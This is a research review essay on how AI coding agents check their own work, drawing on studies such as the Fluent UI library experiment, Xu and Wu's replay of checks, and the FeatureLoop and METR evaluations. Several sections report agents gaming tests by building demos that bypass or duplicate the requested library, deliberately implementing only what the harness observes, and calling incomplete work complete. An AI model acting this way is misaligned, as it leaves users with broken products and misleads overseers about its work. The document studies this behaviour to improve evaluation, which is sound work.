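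This also affects the comparison with c0. The researchers wrote the c0 demos themselves and made them call the libraries, so no part of a c0 library could be classed as dead. A part could still be missing, and one arguably was. According to the paper's appendix, one of Claude's c0 libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the main results mark that part as fine. The contrast between 0 of 6 affected runs in c0 and 7 of 12 in the other conditions is therefore overstated.

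The missing parts are better evidence of harm, because users can't import them at all. All eight missing parts come from three runs in c9. In c3, which had more careful instructions, every library contained all four parts, although two of GPT's demos bypassed three of them.

Access to the tests was also associated with less care elsewhere. Neither agent wrote any unit tests in c3 or c9. Claude included the packaging file in all three c0 runs but in none of the other six, even the four in which the demo used the whole library. This may be partly because Claude chose a different tool to set up the project.

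### The agent that left the tests alone

In one c3 run, GPT displayed the test command's help text but never ran the tests. It built a library, reviewed it and exited after about nine minutes without making a demo. The researchers wrote a demo themselves and scored the library at 161, within the c0 range.

Ma and colleagues conclude that using the tests triggers the problem, not merely having them available. One run is weak evidence for this. Without a demo, the agent had nowhere to duplicate the library's behaviour, so the audit was very unlikely to find dead code. Having the tests available may also have had some effect, because this agent wrote no unit tests of its own, while every c0 agent wrote some.

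The run does count against a simple version of the tool-cost explanation. The agent had ready-made browser tests, and its instructions mentioned them twice. It would have had to build a demo before running them, but agents built one in all eleven other runs with access to the tests, including two runs by the same model in c3.

### When a browser test checks the wrong thing

Ma and colleagues use the term "building to the test" for satisfying the available tests while leaving the requested product unused or unbuilt. Their case suggests that checking at a higher level is not always enough. The tests used real clicks and key presses in a real browser, which would have been close to ideal if the user had asked for a web page. But the user had asked for a library, so the browser tests were only a proxy check wherever the demo bypassed the library.

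The web shop can have the same problem. Suppose it wants to give its discount calculation to other shops as a library. The agent writes the library, then builds a sample checkout with its own copy of the formula. When a browser test enters SAVE10, the checkout shows $36. The test runs only the copy, so it passes even though another shop that imports the library charges $40.

More browser tests of the same demo would not reveal the problem, because the demo behaves correctly. Building to the test therefore differs from overfitting, where a program passes the tests the agent can see and fails others. *SpecBench* (2026) measures overfitting on 30 programming tasks by comparing scores on visible and hidden tests. A hidden test would catch GPT's unused resize code only if it called the library.

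To bypass the product, an agent also needs somewhere else to put the behaviour. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, gave an agent a specification and a few visible tests for each of three small Python services, and the final programs passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. Each service was a single class that the tests called directly, and the agent had no separate demo where it could put the behaviour instead. The services were also much smaller than the Fluent UI table and had precise written specifications, so the design of the tests is only one possible reason for the better result.

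A grader can close this gap by supplying its own small application that imports the library. That was difficult in this experiment because the task file fixed the names of the visible components but let each agent design the code behind them. The researchers had to adapt their c0 demos to each library by hand, and the longest adapter was 382 lines. If the task fixed the library's whole public interface in advance, one application could test every submission. Alternatively, the grader could keep the agent's demo and repeat the ablation, rejecting any library whose code can be disabled without a test failing.

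### Does the agent lack "validation self-awareness"?

Ma and colleagues propose that both results come from a lack of "validation self-awareness", their term for a competent engineer's disposition to choose a check that fits the product and run it without being asked. They write that no agent showed it in any of the 18 runs. In c0 the agents chose unit tests that couldn't reach the interactive behaviour, and in c3 and c9 they adopted the check they were given.

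This is the missing-disposition explanation, and c0 supports it to some extent. The agents had time, an internet connection and a task file that mentioned the table's appearance "as rendered in the browser", but none of them checked it in a browser. The companies' launch announcements had suggested that the models would do better. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* says that the model "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back". In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), engineers who tried the model early say it predicts testing needs "without explicit prompting". Neither statement strictly contradicts the experiment, because writing unit tests is also a way to verify output.

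However, the figure of 18 runs is misleading, because only the six c0 runs test which check an agent chooses unprompted. The c9 instructions told the agent which check to use and the c3 instructions suggested it, so an agent that followed them had little occasion to choose. Even the c0 instructions made a general request to verify the work. Those runs show agents picking a poor check after that request, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents would have started checking on their own.

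The seven runs with dead or missing code fit the training-reward explanation at least as well. An agent that has learned to make tests pass would work hard on whatever the tests cover and neglect the rest, including its own unit tests and the packaging. One GPT agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and the audit later found three parts missing from its library. But such remarks are weak evidence about motives. A Claude agent in c3 made a similar remark about "the minimum implementation needed" to satisfy the tests, yet it delivered a library that its demo used throughout. The researchers didn't vary the models' training, and they leave open whether it caused the behaviour.

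It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were falling short. Remarks about matching the tests suggest that some did. The closing messages suggest otherwise, since an agent that describes a missing library as complete may not have noticed that it is missing.

The sample is too small to say much about differences between the conditions or the models. Code was dead or missing in 2 of 6 runs in c3 and 5 of 6 in c9, and the split between Claude and GPT was also 2 of 6 against 5 of 6. With no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 24% of the time. Even a real difference between c3 and c9 would be hard to interpret, because the c9 instructions removed the warning, moved the test command under the goal, changed the rule for stopping and dropped some advice on how to build the library. The evidence for the tests' effect on scores is much stronger, because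 the best c0 run reached 189 and the worst run that used the tests reached 221.

A difference between Claude and GPT could also come from the harness, since Copilot CLI gives each model its own system prompt and tools. *PhysCodeGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to reconstruct physical scenes, reports that the Codex harness included an instruction to "proactively run tests, lint" and do whatever else was needed to finish the task. A user watching that agent might mistake the effect of this instruction for the model's own initiative.

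Other evidence suggests the habit varies a lot between models. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) had six models build the same task-management server with identical tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a demonstration of the whole program in every trial, GPT-5 did so in 53% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. The effort of running the program can't easily explain this, because every model could run it with the same kind of command. But the weaker models may have struggled to produce anything worth running, and if the prompt asked for the demonstration, the figures partly reflect how well each model follows instructions, as well as whether it checks its work unprompted.

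Ma and colleagues present their study as evidence that the behaviour exists, and they say that how common it is remains an open question. They suggest repeating the study with other agents and products, and with weaker signals, such as telling the agent only how many tests it has passed.

A simpler addition would be a version of c0 with one more sentence asking the agent to try the library in a browser. Ma and colleagues infer that the agents were able to check their work and lacked only the disposition, partly because one of them ran the supplied tests 114 times. But running a supplied command is much easier than building a demo and working out which of a table's many behaviours to try. The best model Kong and colleagues tested in a browser found only a third of the known defects. If the extra sentence raised the c0 scores sharply, a missing disposition would be the better explanation. If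 the agents tried the library in a browser and still missed the same behaviours, they would need better testing skills as well as a reminder.

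## Experiments on what a passing check shows

In the Fluent UI experiment, the unit tests the agents chose couldn't cover much of the missing behaviour. For bug fixes, researchers can measure this weakness in each check by running it on the code from before the fix. A check that passes on both the buggy and the fixed code is no evidence that the bug is gone.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of an agent fixing how a program formats dates for different countries. The agent edits the code and writes a test that checks whether the formatted date is text. The test passes, but it would have passed before the edit too, because the program already returned text, in the wrong format.

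### Replaying each check on three versions of the code

To find out how common such checks are, Xu and Wu built a system that works in three steps:

1. After the agent's first edit to the product, the system records every command that checks the code, together with the state of the files at that moment.
2. It separates the files the agent wrote for testing from the agent's changes to the product.
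3. It adds the testing files to the buggy code, the agent's patched code and the developers' own fix, and runs the command on each.

Without step 2, the agent's fix would travel to the buggy version along with the test. The rerun on the agent's own code shows whether the result is stable, and the other two reruns give each passing check one of four roles:

| Role of the passing check | On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | Checks | Share |
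|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-discriminating | Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Candidate-specific | Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% |
| Regression-only | Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Misleading | Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% |

A bug-discriminating check, the strongest kind, fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. In the web shop, it could be a test that SAVE10 reduces a $40 basket to $36, if the old code charged $39.90. A candidate-specific check also fails on the buggy code, but it would fail on the developers' fix too, because it tests for a detail that only the agent's patch has, such as the wording of an error message. A regression-only check confirms that something still works, such as a basket without a discount code. A misleading check passes on the old behaviour and fails on the correct one.

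The figures come from 643 runs of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol on 110 bugs in 64 software projects. The agents ran 3,730 checks in all. The table leaves out 797 that did not pass when the agent ran them, 370 that gave no comparable result on another version, and 15 that gave a different result when repeated.

Regression-only and misleading checks together make up 46.0% of the passing checks in the table. Regression-only checks can still be useful, since careful programmers rerun old tests to see that nothing has broken, and those tests should pass on the old code. The figure pools all the runs, including those in which the researchers nudged the agent towards better checks, so it may be higher for agents left alone.

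In 23.8% of the runs without a nudge, the agent submitted a patch after at least one comparable check had passed, but none of those checks failed on the buggy code. Xu and Wu call this an evidence-inadequate closure. In another 72.9% of the runs without a nudge, at least one check failed on the buggy code and passed on the patched code.

Runs with better evidence also solved more bugs. When Xu and Wu added the quality of the evidence to a statistical model, the model's chance of ranking a solved run above an unsolved one rose from 52% to 69%. This is only a correlation, and some bugs may be easier both to test and to fix.

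### Telling the agent how its check behaves on the buggy code

An agent normally sees only that its check has passed. Xu and Wu tested whether it would check better if it also learned the result on the buggy code. Each of the 110 bugs went through three conditions, twice in each:

- In the baseline, the agent received no extra messages.
- In the reminder condition, a message followed each new passing check and warned that it "may cover only part of the reported issue".
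- In the feedback condition, the system replayed the check on the buggy code and reported the result. If the check passed there as well, the message explained that it didn't distinguish the two versions.

The reminder and the feedback had the same structure and urged the agent equally strongly to reconsider its evidence, so any difference in their effects should come from the information about the buggy code.

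| Share of runs | Baseline | Reminder | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted with inadequate evidence | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Ran at least one check that fails on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Solved the task | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, the feedback cut inadequately supported endings by 7.8 percentage points (p = 0.0029) and raised the share of runs with bug-discriminating evidence by 7.4 points (p = 0.011). The share of solved tasks hardly changed, with an estimated difference of +0.5 points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to +4.7).

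The first two effects are probably real but may be too small to matter. Both estimates fall short of 10 points, which Xu and Wu had set before the experiment as the smallest effect of interest. The feedback also gave the agent almost exactly the quantity they were measuring. An agent could improve that quantity by adding one more test that fails on the old code, without learning anything that changes its patch. The solve rate, a more independent measure, showed no clear gain.

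The agent could have obtained the same information by undoing its edit and rerunning the check. The replays took a median of 11 seconds per run, so running time hardly explains why agents so often stopped without doing this. The explanation that agents lack the disposition to do it fits better, but then a reminder should have helped a lot. With gpt-5.6-sol, the reminder alone lowered inadequate endings by only 3.2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.15). Because the reminder did not suggest a method, a message telling the agent to try its check on the old code would be a stronger test of that explanation.

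Two smaller follow-ups on 20 of the bugs had different results. With gpt-5.6-terra, a second model from the same family, the reminder lowered inadequate endings by 7.5 points and the feedback added nothing detectable. In the other follow-up, gpt-5.6-sol worked in a harness that required a plan at the start and a verification phase before submission. Without any message, the rate of inadequate endings was 8.3%, compared with 18.9% for the same bugs in the ordinary harness. This suggests that a fixed verification step can reduce inadequate endings as much as the feedback does, although 20 bugs are too few to compare the two precisely.

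### The Django flush case, line by line

A check that fails on the buggy code and passes on the patched code can still accept a patch that does the wrong thing. The Django patch that Gao examined is an example. Django's management commands print their progress through a wrapper around the output stream. Programs often hold text in a buffer before sending it on, and a call to "flush" is supposed to send it immediately.

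The wrapper's flush did nothing. Riccardi, in *flush() on self.stdout/stderr management commands doesn't work*, reported that during a long database migration, the user saw only the heading "Running migrations:" until the work was over. The migration's name then appeared together with "OK", although the name should have appeared first, while the migration was still running.

The official fix makes the wrapper's flush call the underlying stream's flush. Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, produced essentially the same solution. Qwen3-Coder-30B, another small open model, produced the patch that instead flushes on every write.

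Django's test replaces the stream's flush with a stand-in that records whether anything has called it. The table follows the test from top to bottom and marks where a flush reaches the stream:

| Step | Buggy code | Official fix | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stdout.write('Working...')` | None | None | Flush |
| `stdout.flush()` | None | Flush | None |
| `stdout.write('OK')` | None | None | Flush |
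| Python discards the wrapper | None | Flush | None |
| Has anything called the stream's flush? | No, so the test fails | Yes, so the test passes | Yes, so the test passes |

With Qwen's patch, the explicit flush on the second line still has no effect, but the writes around it satisfy the test.

The fourth line also surprised Gao, who expected the official fix to produce one flush and observed two. The second flush probably comes from Python's cleanup, which closes a stream object when discarding it, and closing the object calls flush. When Gao deleted the explicit flush from the test, the official fix still passed. A test written for the explicit flush can therefore pass without one, even on correct code.

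Gao then wrote a stricter test, which clears the record after the first write and accepts only a flush during the explicit call. The official fix and Devstral's patch pass it, but Qwen's patch fails. A second new test uses an output object that can be written to but has no flush of its own. The buggy code and the official fix both work with this object, but Qwen's patch crashes on it.

Checking the user-facing effect would probably not have exposed the patch's defect if the agent had only rerun the migration that Riccardi described, because every write now flushes and the migration's name would appear on time. The defect affects other programs that use Django, such as one that writes straight to the stream and then calls the wrapper's flush, or one that supplies an output object without a flush method. This failure differs from that of the agent that never opens the checkout page, because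 the test ran at a reasonable level but was too loose.

The case also shows a limit of the replay method. The official test fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. It also passes on both Qwen's patch and Devstral's correct patch, so the replay results are the same for each. These results show that the test is sensitive to the bug, but not that the requested operation made it pass.

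Gao does not estimate how common such cases are. The main study covers 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, chosen for their relevance to the question. The flush case is a single patch. Larger models may make this mistake less often.

A separate search by Gao is closer to the wrong-level check. It covered 2,283 agent submissions and confirmed five scripts that imitate the project's behaviour instead of running it. All five passed on the buggy code, on the agent's patch and on the official fix, while tests of the real behaviour passed only on the official fix. In two cases the agent submitted its patch voluntarily after its script passed, and in the other three it ran out of budget. One script loaded the real Django but faked the step that fetches data, so the code that sorts the database query never ran. Importing the product is therefore not enough to show that a script tests it.

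### What happens when agents write more tests, or fewer

If so many checks reveal little about the bug, agents might do just as well without them. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality. All six models worked in a simple harness that recommends testing edge cases but doesn't enforce it.

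GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new tests in 0.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 83% of the tasks and solved 74.4%, only 2.6 points more. Each model wrote tests at similar rates in the tasks it solved and the tasks it failed.

These figures count only new test files with conventional names, so they miss agents that run the project's existing tests or try something out with a single command. GPT-5.2 wrote almost no tests, but it did run some. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted test commands instead and found an average of 2.0 per task in 115 runs of GPT-5.2 in the same harness.

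Most of the tests that agents wrote also printed values more than they checked them. In the tasks it solved with the help of new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 25 print statements per task and about 5 comparisons with an expected value. A printed value can be informative, but the model has to judge for itself whether it is right.

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt. They asked two models that had written few or a moderate number of tests to add at least one new test file, and told two that had written many not to write any new test files or scripts.

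| Model | Instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as intended | Solved before | Solved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 322 | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 185 | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 342 | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 376 | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the four changes in the number of tasks solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks, lost 27 others, and used more tokens. The two discouraged models solved slightly fewer tasks at a much lower cost.

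The losses may still be real. In the 376 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 29 that it had failed, a net loss of about 5 percentage points. It made up some of this loss in the remaining tasks, where its test writing did not change in the intended way, so the overall result is hard to interpret. A loss of 5 points would be larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Chen and colleagues treat as small.

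They also looked for bugs where tests might matter, and found eight that some model solved only after it began writing tests and another model no longer solved after it stopped writing them. Most were small errors with a clear trigger and precise expected behaviour. These cases may suggest where tests help, but eight is too few to establish it.

The discouraged agents could still run existing tests. Lin and colleagues told agents not to run any of the project's code and left out the software needed to run it. On 200 tasks, Claude Code and Codex together solved 68.5% without execution and 69.75% with it. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without execution.

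This result is weakened by the fact that Claude Code didn't always obey and occasionally still got a usable test result. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands for 100 of the tasks, it solved 63, compared with 67 with unrestricted execution. None of the differences is statistically significant, but in five of the six main comparisons the samples were too small to show that the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points.

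### Is this an argument for skipping checks?

For bugs like these, the results do support running fewer checks, since many checks seem to find few of the remaining defects. Lin and colleagues looked at the tasks that an agent failed both with and without execution. Among the failed runs in which the agent tested its edits, its own tests passed at least once in 81% of runs for Claude Code and in all runs for Codex. Even tests from a dedicated generator miss many bad patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an experiment in which 21.8% of one model's patches and 33.0% of another's failed the hidden evaluation after passing such tests.

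There is another possible reading: better tests would have helped, but SWE-bench couldn't reward the repair of defects that its hidden tests don't cover.

The same grader does reward better tests in some conditions, so that reading is only partly right. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between two agents. A test agent reads the bug report and the buggy code, without ever seeing a patch, and writes a test that has to fail on that code. A repair agent then gets up to five chances to revise its patch against this test, which it isn't allowed to change.

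When GPT-5.6 wrote the tests and repaired the code, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 81.5% without the test to 85.7% with it. When a small Qwen model did both, the share fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. The same Qwen repair agent solved 65.3% when it used tests from GPT-5.6.

The difference comes largely from the tests. GPT-5.6 wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for 87.8% of the tasks, while Qwen did so for only 22.2%. Xu and Wu define a bug-discriminating check by the same two conditions. Some of GPT-5.6's gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the tests, but Qwen also had extra attempts and got worse with its own tests.

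*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests* therefore does not settle the question, because its prompts changed how many tests the agents wrote without requiring them to fail on the old code. *ReProAgent* (2026), which presents a system for generating tests that reproduce a reported bug, also found a benefit. With the system's tests, an older agent solved 153 tasks instead of 143.

The feedback from Xu and Wu improved the evidence without raising the solve rate, but their confidence interval for the change in solve rate reaches 4.7 points, so it doesn't exclude a gain like the 4.2 points that Tao and colleagues measured. The designs also differ in who writes the test. In Xu and Wu's feedback condition, one agent wrote both the patch and the checks. A separate test agent can still share the repair agent's misunderstanding, but it hasn't seen the patch.

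Better tests help less when a task involves many behaviours. On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks each have more hidden tests, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score by only 0.7 points. Feedback from the grader's tests raised it by 11.8 points, so a better check could have helped. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single test focused on one behaviour leaves the others untested, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

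A grader made of hidden tests can thus reward a better check if the check finds a defect that those tests cover. For other defects the objection stands, and it also applies outside benchmarks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make real software faster. Only 11% of the changes came with a performance test or benchmark, and the kind of test had no detectable link to whether the project accepted the change. When the researchers reran 30 accepted changes, 18 delivered the improvement, but 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. The attached tests could not have distinguished these two groups.

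### From buggy code to a page

The replay method shows what a check is sensitive to, which can differ from what the user experiences. Suppose the shop has two errors: the price function takes off ten cents instead of ten percent, and the checkout page ignores the function and charges the full $40. The agent repairs only the function and writes a unit test that expects $36. The test fails on the old code but passes on the agent's patch and on the developers' fix, which repaired both errors. The method therefore assigns the test the best of the four roles, even though the customer still pays $40 with the agent's patch.

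The method would work just as well with a browser session. Researchers could replay the same clicks in all three versions of the shop and read the totals, which would be $40, $40 and $36. But the method can only classify checks that an agent ran, and an agent that never opens the page leaves no session to replay. The method therefore can't detect the missing checks along the user's path that Feng and colleagues counted in their failed runs.

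When a feature is new, failing on the old code is very weak evidence that a test is good. If the shop never had discount codes, almost any test of them fails on the old code, even one that only checks whether the new function returns a number. Xu and Wu set a check aside when it fails only because it needs code that the agent has just added, so for a new feature many checks would go unused. Their experiment and the others on SWE-bench also use reported issues in existing software, mostly Python packages. A good unit test can come close to the user-facing effect there, so a higher-level check has less left to find than it would in a web shop.

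## Benchmarks: where the agent's check and the graded behaviour part

A benchmark can expose a check made at the wrong level if its grader uses the software as a user would. In the web shop, an agent that tested only the price function would fail if the grader opened the checkout page and found an incorrect total of $40.

A product can pass the agent's check and still not satisfy the user because of two gaps. The agent–grader gap, seen in this example, is the difference between what the agent checks and what the grader measures. The grader–user gap is the difference between what the grader measures and what the user experiences, and it appears if the grader also runs only the unit test. Researchers can study the agent–grader gap by comparing the agent's checks with its grade. To measure the grader–user gap, someone has to judge the same product again from closer to the user's position.

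### FeatureLoop: requests that grow in stages

FeatureLoop, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, is mainly useful for studying the gap between what an agent checks and what the grader tests. Its 61 tasks come from 34 public repositories. Feng and colleagues ran 12 models from the summer of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on every task in three workflows, for a total of 2,196 runs. All runs used Claude Code as the harness.

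Each task starts with one request and grows over two to eight stages. A task on Excalidraw, an online drawing program, has six:

1. Selecting a shape brings up a "Grow" menu.
2. The menu adds a second shape, joined to the first by an arrow attached at both ends.
3. The arrow finds a new route when the user drags either shape.
4. The user can change a shape's type without losing its text, style or arrows.
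5. The user can blur parts of the drawing, and the blur also appears in exported images.
6. A shape can clip the content above it to its own outline, and this works together with the earlier features.

After each stage, the grader checks that the new behaviour, everything the user has requested so far, and the features the program had before the task all work. It checks them through public entry points, which for Excalidraw means opening menus, dragging shapes, saving and reloading the drawing, and exporting it. A run succeeds only if everything passes at the end.

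Feng and colleagues took some care to make the grader reliable. Separate authors, mostly AI agents, wrote the tests and the reference solution from the same specification, without seeing each other's work. The tests for each new stage had to fail on the previous stage's reference solution and pass on the new stage's. This closely resembles the replay that Xu and Wu used on agents' checks, but it tests the grader instead. Human reviewers also ran the reference solution at every stage.

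### What the failed runs have in common

The figure of 75.3% for missing or misdirected checks comes from one of the three workflows, in which the agent received reports of its failures. Feng and colleagues reviewed all 263 runs that failed in this workflow, using the agent's actions, its changes to the code and the test results. They gave each run one primary cause, the earliest mistake that explained the failure:

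| Primary cause | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour or API differs from the request | 70 | 26.6% |
| The code doesn't build or run | 69 | 26.2% |
| The new code exists, but the user's path doesn't reach it | 57 | 21.7% |
| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 | 14.8% |
| Other | 28 | 10.6% |

A run could also receive secondary labels. One marks runs in which the agent omitted a relevant check along the user's path or checked a substitute, and 198 of the 263 runs have it.

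This group includes the merge routine whose test passes while the live endpoint keeps its old behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash made a similar mistake in several runs by testing a component it had explicitly registered with the program, when users would get the default one.

In another run, Grok 4.6 was extending NextChat, a browser-based chat application. It repaired the first stage after a failure report, but its work on the second stage introduced a runtime error, "message.content is not iterable". The error remained through the other four stages while the agent added code for profiles, a launch feature, a status display and themes. The final program met one of the six groups of requirements. Trying the chat once after the second stage would probably have revealed the error.

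Feng and colleagues classified only the failed runs, not the 469 successful ones, so the figure can't show that skipping the user's path causes failure. Hindsight may also inflate the figure, because a reviewer of a failed run knows which behaviour is broken and can look for a check of it. If the agent had run that check, it might have fixed the defect, and the run would not have been among the failures.

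Such figures also depend heavily on what the reviewer is looking for. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 tasks that would each take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. They had GPT-5.5 read 526 failed runs. It flagged some weakness in the agent's validation in 524 of them (99.6%), but poor self-verification was the main reason for failure in only 21 (4.0%). The 75.3% in FeatureLoop is more specific than the 99.6% because it concerns the user's path, but it is still a secondary label.

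The lack of a convenient browser can't explain most of the 198 failed runs labelled as having a missing or misdirected check. Browser applications account for only 58 of the 263 failures, so at least 140 of those 198 runs involved other kinds of software. Command-line tools had the most failures, 107, and the user's path through such a tool is usually a command that the agent could run in its shell.

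A simple lack of reminders can't explain them either. The counts for each model imply that all 263 failed runs had received at least one failure report. These reports describe problems in the user's terms, for example that the blur appears on the canvas but not in the exported image. They didn't tell the agent to try the software, though, and the check it omitted may have concerned a different problem from the reported one.

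### What outside correction adds

The three workflows have the same final requirements and the same final tests. They differ in when the agent learns the requirements and whether anyone reports its failures:

| Workflow | Successful runs | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements upfront | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| Requests in stages | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| Requests in stages, with failure reports | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

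Staged requests raised success by 11.3 percentage points, although nobody told the agent about its mistakes. Each new request gave it another session with the code, and the average run used 75% more tokens. The improvement could have come from the smaller steps or just from the additional work.

Failure reports added another 12.4 points. After a failed stage, a separate model described up to two of the observed problems in a message, and the agent could revise its work at most twice before the next request. When reports were available, 119 runs succeeded where the same model had failed the same task without them, and 28 failed where it had succeeded. In 57 of the 119, the agent never received a report, so its success must have another cause, most likely ordinary variation between runs. But variation also turns successes into failures, so the net gain is still good evidence that the reports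 help.

The reports rarely led to a complete repair. In 733 cases, an agent failed a stage on its first response and received a report. Only 113 of these stages, or 15.4%, passed in full within two revisions, 95 of them after the first revision. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the highest rates of final success but recovered only 8.5% of its failed stages. Grok 4.6 recovered the largest share, 24.7%, but also broke working features more often than any other model.

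Agents did not repair most of these stages even after receiving a report of what a user would see, so many probably had trouble finding the cause or making the repair, in addition to failing to look. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because stages that fail at the first attempt tend to be hard. Nine tasks that no model solved account for 108 of the 263 final failures. Each report also named at most two problems, but a stage counted as repaired only if it met every requirement so far.

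Agents repaired 35 of 70 failed stages in services, such as web servers, but only 7 of 188 in browser applications. This is consistent with agents finding it hard to check a page, but the browser tasks are also larger, with an average of 17 tests compared with 4 for services. The benchmark also includes only seven browser tasks.

Feedback from a browser led to larger gains in *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 50 tasks starts with a deliberately vague request, such as one for a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. The coding agent builds the site, and a second agent runs a list of test cases in a real browser. A language model then turns the failures into feedback for the next round. The coding agent never sees the detailed specification that the test cases come from.

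With GPT-5.4 as the coding model, the difficulty-weighted share of test cases passed rose from 56.6% in the first round to 82.1% in the second and 90.1% in the third. Only 52% of the sites passed every test case, the best result in the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a different harness, reached 89.4% after three rounds. With the full specification at the start but only one round, it reached 68.1%.

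The agent had three attempts with page feedback but only one with the full specification, so the experiment doesn't show that looking at the page is worth more than a good specification. Besides reporting defects, the feedback also revealed requirements that the agent had no way of knowing, such as what the shop should do when a product is out of stock. FeatureLoop separates these two kinds of message, so its smaller gains are a better estimate of what failure reports add. A version of Asuka-Bench with three rounds, the full specification and no feedback would help to separate the causes.

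### Grading one product at two levels

Both benchmarks grade at a single level. Grading the same product at two levels can show what a lower-level grader would miss. Desai and colleagues do this for four of their 20 tasks, in which the agent has to build a working imitation of a well-known product. Three, modelled on Slack, Mastodon and Excel, require both levels. The fourth, an imitation of Amazon's S3 storage service, has an optional browser stage.

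In the Slack task, the agent has to build a chat service that runs on three servers, keeps messages in the same order on all of them, and continues to work if one server crashes. In the first grading stage, ordinary tests send requests to the service, open connections through an older chat protocol and shut down a server. In the second stage, an AI agent opens the service in a browser, tries to use it according to a list of criteria, such as signing up, finding a channel and writing a message, and records what happens. A separate judge then scores the service from this record.

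The reward is the lower of the two stages' scores, so a good score in one stage can't compensate for a failure in the other. If the tests give 1 and the browser stage gives 0, the reward is 0, whereas an average would give 0.5 to a chat service that nobody could use.

In one Slack trial, the service passed its backend and protocol tests, but the browser agent then found that the registration window wouldn't let users through to the chat. Even if messages, channels and crash recovery all worked, a person who opened the page couldn't use them. If Desai and colleagues had graded only the backend and protocols, they would have missed this defect, leaving it in the grader–user gap.

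Desai and colleagues don't report how many products passed one stage and failed the other, and their analysis of failed runs leaves out the product imitations. We therefore know from the Slack trial that such products exist, but not how common they are. The benchmark must have produced the data needed to count them, since thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted each task five times, which makes 195 attempts at the three tasks that require both stages.

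In this benchmark, an agent's work can also pass its own tests and fail the official ones because its tests cover too few cases. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that run in browsers and elsewhere. Its own tests produced 34,212 passes and no failures, but the official tests failed. The official tests included cases that the interpreter handled incorrectly and the agent's tests had silently accepted. Both sets of tests ran the interpreter on the same kind of input, so the agent had tested at a suitable level.

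End-to-end grading is older than these benchmarks. SWE-Lancer, a February 2025 benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, tested the finished software through its user interface. Desai and colleagues note that engineers had verified its tests three times. But a single end-to-end score can't show how many failed solutions would have passed a lower-level test.

Even a grader that tests through a public entry point may not follow the user's path. In a FeatureLoop task on 1Panel, a program for managing servers, Qwen 3.8 Flash wrote an endpoint that relied on a validation component created when the server starts. The endpoint failed when called directly through the router, the part of the program that passes requests on, without the normal startup. After one failure report, the agent moved the validation into the endpoint's own code, and the stage passed. Feng and colleagues present this as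 a successful repair, and the new code is probably more robust, but a user who started the server normally might never have seen the failure.

### Comparing tests with maintainers' judgements

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has studied the grader–user gap by asking people to judge patches that had already passed tests. Its first comparison, *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers on 38% of the tasks (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed the patches and counted one as ready to merge only if it had no missing functionality, poor test coverage, poor documentation, formatting errors or other code problems. METR concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what the agents can do, but the size of the effect was very uncertain because the study had few tasks, one model and no outside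 reviewers.

The second comparison, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, is larger and more careful. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They decided whether they would accept each one and, if not, gave their main reason.

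Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. METR therefore also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treats this as the highest score a model can reasonably reach. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

On average, the models' scores from the SWE-bench tests were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers, and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted ones. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for disagreement among them.

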